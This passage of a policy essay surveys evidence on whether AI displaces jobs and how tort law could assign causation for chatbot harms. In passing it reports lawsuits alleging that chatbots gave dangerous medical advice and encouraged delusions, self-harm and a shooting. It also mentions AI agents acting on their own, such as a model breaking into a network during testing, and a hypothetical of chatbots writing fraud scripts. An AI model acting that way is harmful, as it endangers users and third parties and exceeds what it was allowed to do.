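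The number of tasks AI can do is a poor guide to the number of jobs it displaces. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful and found that 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* likewise predicts that AI will take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

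### Difference-in-differences

Economists estimate displacement by comparing actual employment with what it would have been without AI. In the usual method, difference-in-differences, they infer that baseline from workers whom AI affects less.

In the best-known example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, a rating of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Then they compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with those of the same age in the other three. The table sets employment in each group to 100 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

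| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Less exposed occupations | 100 | 110 | +10 |

The difference between the two changes is 21 points. As a ratio, 89 is 19% below 110, which is the figure the researchers emphasise.

This calculation uses 110 as Y(0), the employment that the more exposed occupations would have had without AI. That figure is correct only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but it is more plausible if employment in the two groups changed at similar rates in earlier years.

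The method also assumes that AI did not affect the comparison group. If a graduate who would have become a junior programmer takes a restaurant job instead, the comparison counts that move twice, as a job lost in the exposed group and a job gained in the comparison group.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used similar reasoning to study industrial robots. *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared 722 local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. Some areas were more exposed to robots because they had more jobs in industries that adopted them quickly, such as car manufacturing. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The more exposed areas had not followed a different trend before 1990, which supports the comparison. Chatbots are harder to study this way because they became available everywhere at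 once.

### When interest rates hit the same occupations

The parallel trends assumption fails if something else reduces employment more in the exposed occupations than in the others at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. If higher rates alone would have stopped growth in the more exposed occupations and left the others unaffected, employment in the exposed occupations would have stayed at 100 without AI, so AI would account for only 11 of the 21 points. If higher rates would have reduced employment there to 89, AI would account for none of the 21 points, but the four numbers in the table would be the same in every case.

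Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that interest rates are the most plausible explanation. They analysed 238 million job advertisements and found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. They also doubt that firms could have reorganised around AI so quickly, since OpenAI released the tool for building its model into other software only in March 2023. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but anyone with the same data can check the dates.

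They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like job loss specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because workers from the group below replace those who age out.

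In a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the most exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive but has little exposure to AI. Their later revision compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, and adjusting for interest rates only narrows the gap for young workers from 17.9% to 17.8%. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

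In their reply, the researchers concede that other factors probably explain at least some of the decline before 2024. When they adjusted for changes in each firm's overall employment, the gap became noticeable only in that year. Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the later decline, because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

#### Education and earlier trends

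Education is a more serious problem for the estimate. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who are now in their early twenties. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from 18% to 9%. It isn't clear which figure is better. The adjustment corrects an error if employers stopped hiring graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, but it removes part of AI's real effect if AI mainly replaces knowledge people learn in college.

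The groups had also diverged before ChatGPT, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. They have since fallen roughly another 17 points relative to the least exposed. The end of a pandemic boom could explain the first decline, but not the further drop below the 2018–19 level.

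#### A headline figure that changed

Earlier versions of the Stanford study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%. Those figures adjusted for what was happening in each firm, but the latest figure of 19% does not, so comparing them overstates how much the gap grew. Without the adjustment, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The adjusted estimates also became more sensitive to technical choices after the researchers improved their data.

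Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Using the 19% figure in a rule as a measure of displacement would go beyond what they claim.

### Firms that adopt AI

An exposure score shows what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not employers there use it. Other studies therefore compare firms or workers that have adopted AI with those that have not. But adopters differ from non-adopters from the start. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots, and who did so, earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but had also earned more before chatbots existed.

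A comparison of changes in earnings and hours, instead of their levels, found that chatbots had an average effect close to zero and ruled out one larger than 2%. Employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change either. Young people's employment was declining in several occupations exposed to AI in Denmark too, but the decline was no worse at workplaces that had adopted chatbots.

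A study from Denmark's central bank, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), reached a different result. It followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and found that their growth fell well below its earlier rate.

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, according to a survey in late 2024 | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 |
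| Baseline | Changes at workplaces that did not encourage it | Each firm's own trend from 2021–22, compared with how far non-adopters strayed from theirs |
| Data end | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Effect on employment | No more than 2% either way | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |

The extra year of data explains only part of the disagreement, because the central bank's estimate had already reached 6% after two years. The definition of an adopter may matter more, since some workplaces in the first study may have begun to encourage chatbots only months before the survey, which would have left little time for staffing to change. The effect the central bank found also came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff.

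A firm can fall below its trend without shrinking. If a firm with 100 employees had been growing by 4% a year, it would have about 112 after three more years at that rate. If it still has 100, it is 11% below trend, even if nobody has lost a job. Bonin and colleagues found that the gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. They calculated each firm's trend from only two years during the pandemic recovery, so it may be a poor guide to how the firm would have grown later.

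Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, because the same strategy may lead a firm both to adopt AI and to hire fewer people. For example, an owner who had already decided to keep a firm small might buy AI software for that reason.

#### Looking for adoption that firms did not choose

Some economists try to isolate AI adoption that is unrelated to a firm's own prospects. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, studied more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States. They estimated how likely each European firm was to use AI from the adoption rates of similar American firms, which the European firm's own troubles cannot influence. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment. The method can still go wrong if whatever led American firms to adopt AI, such as a boom in their industry,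 also directly affected European employment.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, studied foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI, using 154 million employment records from 41 countries. The junior share of the workforce at these affiliates fell relative to comparable ones, but mostly because the affiliates employed more senior people. If an affiliate with 20 junior and 80 senior employees adds 20 more seniors, its junior share falls from 20% to 17% even though no junior jobs are lost. A rule that measured displacement by the junior share would still apply to this affiliate.

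The junior share of employment can also fall because firms hire fewer juniors. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment declined relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired juniors more slowly.

### What official statistics show

National figures have shown little sign of displacement. In October 2025, researchers from Yale's Budget Lab reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the shares of Americans in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady since ChatGPT's release. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's analysis a year later still found no clear sign of an effect on employment.

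Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study the summer of 2026, when AI might have been common enough at work to affect new graduates. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and found no significant relative rise in unemployment. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but that group had not grown significantly either.

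Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, found that unemployment has increased more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. They were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs any faster than before. This is compatible with Fairlie and Wu's result, because they asked whether the summer of 2026 was unusual for graduates, whereas Kaymak compared occupations over almost four years. A slow rise could appear in Kaymak's results without a jump in the latest summer.

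### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different groups of workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point gap, the missing jobs would equal only about 1% of the sample's total employment, a loss that a study of all workers could easily miss.

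Estimates also depend on the source of the data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed in the ADP records, but only 2% in a large Census Bureau survey. The survey's 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 5.5% to a gain of 1.1%. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the Stanford researchers, adds that the difference between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

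Estimates can also depend on how exposure to AI is measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude and found that young workers' employment had fallen in occupations where people mostly have the model do tasks for them. They found no similar decline in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. An exposure score that combines both kinds of use would average these results and understate the decline in the first group.

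Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Strict employment law is unlikely to explain Humlum and Vestergaard's precise estimate of zero, because Denmark's rules make hiring and firing about as easy as in the United States. But their data end in 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since then, so the estimate is weak evidence about 2026.

### Losses outside the adopting firm

#### Jobs that nobody advertised

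Most of the studies that found a loss traced it to reduced hiring. In the ADP data, young workers in the most exposed occupations were leaving their jobs less often than before 2022, and the decline was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) also suggests that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

A job that an employer never advertises leaves almost no record. Nobody receives a layoff notice, and the person who would have got the job does not know it. Official statistics usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not count as an unemployed programmer or accountant. If AI mostly reduces hiring, many employers could truthfully leave the automation box on a layoff notice blank, which may partly explain why none of the New York notices mentioned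 automation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that found tentative signs of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs in California.

#### Competitors and suppliers

A firm that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from firms that do not. Suppose two accounting firms each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and grows to 110 employees, while the other loses clients and shrinks to 80. Comparing them suggests that AI created 30 jobs at the adopter, although together they employ ten fewer people than before. A tax on firms that cut staff because of AI would miss the adopter, which added staff, and the firm that cut staff does not use AI.

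Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found in *Competing with Robots* (2020) that French manufacturers that adopted robots added workers, but that their competitors lost so many that the overall association between robots and employment was negative.

Humlum and Vestergaard call the unknown effect on non-adopters the "missing intercept", because a comparison between two groups cannot reveal a change that affects both. They argue that this effect was small in Denmark because adopters affect other firms mainly by growing, shrinking or changing pay, and the Danish adopters had done none of these. Almost all non-users also said that chatbots had not changed their earnings. The argument was reasonable for 2024, but it is weaker now that the central bank has found small adopters falling behind their trends.

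Comparing AI adopters with non-adopters also misses the effect of firms that stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. These firms count as non-adopters in the data, so their lack of hiring makes employment at adopters look better by comparison. A rule that applies when "a system now does the work" would not cover them either, because there is no system yet.

#### Offsetting hiring

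Estimates for one occupation or firm leave out jobs that AI helps to create elsewhere. National estimates include those jobs, which can offset the losses. But a worker who loses a job in one city gains little from a new one in another, which is a reason to base benefits on the gross loss even if the net change is near zero.

### From an average to one layoff

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would not show which layoffs AI caused. Suppose employers in an occupation would have laid off 10,000 people in a year without AI, and lay off 12,000 with it. AI has added 2,000 layoffs, or one in six of the total. Applying that average to an employer that lays off 60 people would attribute ten of the layoffs to AI, but the true number could be zero at one such employer and 60 at another.

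The figure of one in six is uncertain because 2,000 is a net effect. AI may have caused 3,000 layoffs and prevented 1,000 others by keeping struggling firms in business. In that case, it caused one in four of the layoffs that took place. The totals would be the same if AI had caused 2,000 layoffs and prevented none, so economists cannot tell from the totals which happened.

Studying one worker or firm more closely would not solve the problem. In the Danish data, two-year changes in similar workers' earnings had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Economists can detect an average effect of 2% across thousands of people, but in one person's pay they could not separate it from the effects of promotions, illnesses and changes in hours. Similarly, a firm that is 11% below its trend may have adopted AI, lost a client or failed to find staff.

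A company's own records of planned job cuts could help in some cases, but they are evidence about one decision, of the kind a court might weigh. Economists cannot derive such evidence from an average.

### Which triggers the estimates could support

An average effect is most useful for a rule that treats everyone in a large group alike, such as one that funds retraining for whole groups of occupations. Suppose a rule offered retraining to young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations once AI had reduced their employment by 10%. The ADP estimate of an 18% loss would trigger it. The education-adjusted estimate of 9% would not, though its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 20% to a gain of 1%. The Census Bureau survey, which shows a loss of 2% up to 2024, would not trigger it either. The rule would therefore have to fix the method in advance, because officials who chose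 one after seeing the results could reach whichever answer they preferred.

Effects on smaller groups are harder to measure. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any of their 11 occupations, but warn that the margins of error for single occupations are wide. A trigger for paralegals alone would often respond to random variation. A trigger for a broad group of office occupations would be steadier, but would include some occupations that AI had not harmed.

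A trigger based on a whole sector's employment can count job losses that AI didn't cause. Employment has declined in the Danish industries more exposed to AI, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the decline to firms that adopted it. The rest arose because those industries contained more firms that were shrinking anyway. Attributing the whole decline to AI would overstate the adopters' share by a factor of about four.

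National estimates show no displacement large enough to act on. Unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers*, 2026), far below the 8.5% threshold in Senator Wyden's bill.

None of these estimates can support a duty that depends on a single employer's layoffs, such as a tax on each displaced job or a notice that must state how many jobs were lost to AI. At most, a regulator could look across many notices and investigate if employers as a group reported far fewer losses than the estimates implied. This check would work only for layoffs, and most of the measured effect is in hiring.

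#### How long the estimates take

The fastest figures are published about two months after the period they cover. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), part of a monthly series based on the ADP records, came out in August. The Danish central bank's study, published in September 2026, uses data to late 2025, and Humlum and Vestergaard's March 2026 paper uses data to December 2024. *Robots and Jobs* appeared in a journal 13 years after its data ended.

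A gap also takes time to grow large enough to detect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported theirs in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and economists still disagree about the cause. More time does not always settle such disputes, because the comparison group can disappear. The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues argue that the firms not using it are no longer a credible baseline.

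Even the quickest estimate for the month in which workers receive a 60-day layoff notice would arrive at about the time their jobs end.

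## Causation in liability law

Economists can estimate how many losses AI caused on average, but courts have to decide what caused one particular loss. Someone who sues over an injury must normally show that it would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This test is the oldest counterfactual trigger, and judges have long had to modify it where it produces absurd results. Most of their changes deal with harms that had more than one sufficient cause, and are less useful when nobody knows what a person would have done without a chatbot.

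### The model and the missing safeguard

A claim against an AI developer can depend on whether the harm would have happened without the model, or whether it would have happened if the model had included a particular safeguard. In negligence cases, courts ask about the safeguard, because a defendant owes damages only for harm caused by its carelessness.

In an English case from the 1960s, *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, a hospital sent away a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic, and he died. The hospital had been careless but owed no damages, because the antidote would not have reached him in time even if a doctor had examined him.

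Suppose a chatbot advises a patient with early signs of a blood clot to rest, and the patient becomes gravely ill. A safer version would have recommended going to hospital. The answers depend on what the patient would have done in two situations that never occurred:

| Without the chatbot | With the safer version | Was the model a but-for cause? | Was the missing safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to hospital | Goes to hospital | Yes | Yes |
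| Goes to hospital | Rests anyway | Yes | No |
| Rests | Goes to hospital | No | Yes |
| Rests | Rests | No | No |

A patient might rest despite the safer version's advice because other parts of the answer sounded reassuring. The developer would then escape a negligence claim even though its product made the patient worse off. Conversely, if the patient would have rested without any chatbot, the model did no harm compared with having none, but a careful developer would have prevented the illness.

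Two lawsuits over ChatGPT raise both issues. A Florida pastor alleges that the chatbot's inaccurate medical advice delayed treatment until a massive pulmonary embolism occurred, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his delusions and a suicide attempt because of "a lack of safeguards."

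The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill on AI product liability, also focuses on the developer's failure. Under the text on congress.wiki, a claimant who alleges careless design must prove that the lack of reasonable care was "a proximate cause of harm", not just that the model caused the harm.

Unlike a hospital, a software developer can test half of the counterfactual by rerunning a saved conversation with the missing filter switched on to see how the model responds. The test may need many runs, because the same question can produce different answers. It still cannot show how the user would have reacted to the safer answer.

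Claimants usually cannot run such a test themselves. Herbosch notes in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that the outputs of modern AI are often unpredictable and effectively inexplicable, even to its developers. Herbosch favours narrow requirements such as robust documentation, which would at least preserve evidence for a later dispute.

### Two fires

The but-for test fails when each of two causes was enough to do the harm. Suppose two careless people start separate fires that reach a house at the same moment, and either fire alone would have burned it down. Neither person is a but-for cause, because the other's fire would still have destroyed the house. Under this test, the owner recovers nothing.

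American courts responded with the substantial-factor test. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine may have merged with another fire. Minnesota's Supreme Court accepted that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. This test gives the property owner a remedy but leaves the jury to decide what "substantial" means. In 2010 the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, replaced the phrase with a direct rule for multiple sufficient causes.

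Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). A condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The first fire, the dry wood of the house and the absence of a fire brigade form one such set. Together they were enough to destroy the house, but the other two conditions would not have been enough without the first fire, so that fire is a cause. The second fire is a cause for the same reason.

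Wright's test includes only conditions that actually occurred. If the first fire had destroyed the house an hour before the second arrived, the second would not be a cause, because there would have been no house left to burn.

### One fraud and three chatbots

Suppose a fraudster asks chatbot A for a convincing script and uses it to steal $90,000 from a pensioner. Chatbots B and C would have supplied the same script. All three developers carelessly left out a filter that would have blocked the request.

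Under the but-for test, A's developer can argue that the fraudster would have used B instead. This is the legal equivalent of comparing a model with its competitors, and it likewise lets each developer use the others' carelessness as an excuse. American courts have long rejected this excuse when deciding whether a defendant was careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, even though few tugs had them. But a defendant who loses on carelessness can raise much the same facts again to dispute causation.

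Wright's test leads to a different result. A's script, the fraudster's plan and the pensioner's trust were together sufficient for the theft. The plan and the trust would not have been sufficient if A had refused, so both A's answer and its missing filter were causes. B and C were not causes, because they never supplied a script.

Two other changes to the causation test deal with uncertainty. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant developed a tumour years after her mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. She could not identify which of some 200 companies had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed a claim against companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it could prove that it had not made those pills.

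If investigators know that the fraudster used one of the three chatbots but not which one, market-share liability could divide the loss among the developers. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, they would pay $54,000, $27,000 and $9,000. However, DES was a standard drug, whereas chatbots differ in their safeguards. If C had a better filter than its rivals, it would still pay its full market share, even though its chatbot was less likely to have assisted the fraud. Providers often keep records of conversations, so uncertainty about which chatbot was used is more likely to arise with models that people download and run themselves.

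The loss-of-a-chance doctrine treats a reduced probability of a good outcome as a harm in itself. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis reduced a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, but Washington's Supreme Court allowed his family's claim. Courts that accept the doctrine commonly calculate damages by multiplying the value of the full loss by the lost chance, though most apply it only in medical cases.

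If a court extended the loss-of-chance rule to the fraud, it would ask how likely the fraudster was to give up after A refused. A 20% chance would be worth $18,000. If the fraudster was certain to try B next, the pensioner lost no chance. The table applies each rule to the fraud, assuming the claimant can prove everything except causation.

| Rule | Only A helped | All three gave complete help | One helped, but nobody knows which |
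|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Nobody pays | Nobody pays | Nobody pays |
| Substantial factor | A probably pays | All three probably pay | Nobody pays |
| Wright's test | A pays | All three pay | Nobody pays |
| Market share | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Each pays its share |
| Loss of a chance | A pays for any chance it removed | Nobody pays | Nobody pays |

Legislators can also rule out the argument about competitors in advance. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill, has the same exclusion for public information as SB 53, so pointing to B and C would not help a developer under the bill. But the exclusion concerns catastrophic risk, so a court hearing an ordinary fraud claim would not have to follow it.

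### From a risk ratio to a probability

When no direct evidence shows what would have happened, claimants often rely on statistics. Lawyers and epidemiologists estimate the probability that an exposure caused a given case with this formula:

*probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR*

RR is the ratio of the risk with the exposure to the risk without it. In the first example of an uplift study, 10% of people completed a task without a model and 25% with one. RR is 25/10, or 2.5, and the probability of causation is (2.5 − 1)/2.5, or 60%. Of every 25 successes with the model, 15 are in excess of the number expected without it.

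The standard of proof in most American civil cases is "more likely than not", or a probability above 50%. The formula gives a probability above 50% when RR is above 2, so some courts require evidence that the exposure more than doubled the risk. In 1995 a federal appeals court used this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* to reject claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. Other courts treat a doubled risk as useful evidence but not a requirement.

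A doubling rule is a counterfactual trigger based on a ratio. If a model raises success from 60% to 75%, an increase of 15 percentage points, the probability of causation is only 20%. If it raises success from 0.01% to 0.1%, the probability is 90%. The rule therefore makes causation harder for claimants to prove when the harm was already common.

It also makes the developer pay too much in some groups of cases and nothing in others. Suppose 1,000 people suffer the same injury after using a chatbot. If RR is 2.5, the probability of causation is 60% and all 1,000 can recover in full, although the chatbot accounts for only 600 excess injuries. If RR is 1.8, the probability is 44% and none can recover, although the chatbot accounts for about 440. Paying each person 60% or 44% of their loss would bring total damages closer to the excess harm, but a person whose injury was entirely due to the chatbot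 would recover only part of their loss.

The estimate of 60% also has a wide margin of error. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for RR runs from about 1.3 to 4.9, which gives a probability of causation between about 21% and 80%. A claimant could meet the civil standard on the best estimate alone, even though the data are also compatible with a much weaker effect.

#### Greenland and Robins's objection

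The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that the formula does not, in general, give the probability of causation, because it counts only excess cases. An exposure can also bring forward a harm that would have occurred later, and the formula misses those cases if the study counts only how many people had suffered the harm by its end.

Suppose that in the uplift study, the ten people in every hundred who would have succeeded alone succeed six months earlier with the model. The counts are still 25 and 10, so the formula still gives 60%. But the model affected all 25 successes, since it made 15 possible and sped up the other 10. If each success were a fraud, the ten victims who lost their savings six months early would also have a complaint.

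Greenland and Robins objected to using a doubled risk as a minimum requirement for compensation because a study can show a relative risk below 2 even if the exposure contributed to most of the cases. Failing to show a doubled risk therefore does not prove that causation was unlikely, though their argument doesn't make every weak claim a good one.

#### Bounds instead of a single figure

In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived upper and lower bounds on the probability of causation when the data do not determine it exactly. They asked whether the outcome would have been absent without the exposure, so their bounds apply directly to the but-for test but not to the question of timing. For the uplift study, the bounds are 60% and 100%.

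The lower limit applies if the model never prevents anyone from succeeding, and the upper limit applies if it causes everyone who would have succeeded alone to fail. The study's totals are consistent with both possibilities.

Real users may also differ from randomly assigned volunteers. Suppose half of the people who attempt the task outside the study choose to use the model, and 25% of them succeed, compared with 2% of the rest. A trial on the whole population finds that 10% succeed without the model. The people who chose the model were more capable to begin with, and 18% of them would have succeeded without it, because the average of 18% and 2% is 10%. The lower limit on the probability that the model caused one of their successes is therefore (25 − 18)/25, or 28%, so a claim that looked more likely than not now needs other evidence.

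That evidence could come from the conversation itself. The case against the developer is weaker than the average suggests if the user had a detailed plan before opening the chatbot, and stronger if the chatbot proposed the plan.

### Someone else's deliberate act

A model can be a but-for cause of a harm without its developer being liable. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is a but-for cause of a stabbing if the attacker could not have obtained another weapon, but nobody would normally expect the shop to pay damages. Courts therefore also require the cause to be "proximate", meaning connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability.

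A third party's deliberate crime has traditionally broken the chain of causation, and many courts have treated suicide the same way. The main exception covers acts that the defendant should have foreseen and had a duty to guard against. A psychiatric hospital can't escape liability for careless supervision just because a patient chose to harm himself, since preventing that was part of its job. Much of the litigation over chatbots concerns whether a developer has a duty like the hospital's.

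Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. These arguments concern foreseeability and duty, so the court could accept them without deciding whether the attack would have happened without ChatGPT.

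In the suits over self-harm, the person who acted was also the victim. The claimants allege that the chatbot influenced the person's decision, which would make the act less independent than an ordinary third party's crime. The developer can reply that the person was already in danger. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused their son's death. It said that he had risk factors before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

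The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, when the judge allowed a product liability claim to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites it as an example of courts beginning to treat AI systems as products. The ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused the death, because a court at that stage assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether it had.

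Claimants have continued to file new suits. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. By late 2026 the litigation appeared to have produced settlements and preliminary rulings but no final judgment on whether a chatbot caused a death.

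The defence based on a third party's deliberate act is weaker when an AI agent causes the harm by itself. If a model breaks into a company's network during a test, there may be no human criminal between the developer and the damage. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents involving agents had intensified the debate over responsibility, including for harm during testing.

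A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### Who has to prove the counterfactual

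Before a model's release, who bears the burden of proof depends on how uncertain uplift results are treated. After an injury, a legal presumption can shift that burden from the victim to the developer, who must then show that the harm would have happened anyway.

#### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants do not have to prove that the maker was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

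The directive makes that easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use.

Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with" that defect. In the case of the patient with a blood clot, the claimant would have to show that the chatbot's failure to recommend urgent care was a defect and that serious illness typically follows from such a failure. The developer would then have to prove that the patient would have rested anyway.

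A broader presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes a case excessively difficult for the claimant to prove, even after disclosure. The claimant still has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and national courts decide how much evidence is enough to meet the "likely" standard.

The directive also bars a company from reducing its liability to the victim on the ground that a third party's act contributed to the damage. If a criminal exploits a defect in an AI system and injures someone, the company cannot rely on the crime alone to reduce what it owes. The claimant must first establish the defect and its role in causing the damage. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data but not purely financial losses, so the defrauded pensioner would need to claim under national law.

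The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It divided causation into two links, from the developer's fault to the AI system's output and from the output to the damage. The court would presume the first link if the claimant proved the fault and the second link, and if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. In the patient's case, the claimant might not have had to prove technically why the chatbot gave bad advice, but would still have had to prove that the advice led to the delay.

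The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. National rules of proof, which differ between countries, therefore still govern fault claims. Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for new legislation.

#### The United States

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would leave the general burden of proof on the claimant. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would still let courts infer in some cases that a design defect caused the harm. An inference is weaker than a presumption, because a jury may decline to draw it even if the developer offers no evidence against it.

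The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the final text does not require proof of carelessness, a company whose network a model damaged would not have to identify a safeguard that the developer failed to provide. The company would still have to show that the model's action caused its loss, unless the text also adds a presumption of causation.

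The act would be less useful where a person uses a model as designed. If a fraudster asks for a persuasive letter and gets one, the developer can argue that the output was intended, even if the crime was not. The bill also includes civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A regulator that penalises a company for breaking a rule does not necessarily have to prove that the violation caused harm.

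### Harms too large to pay for

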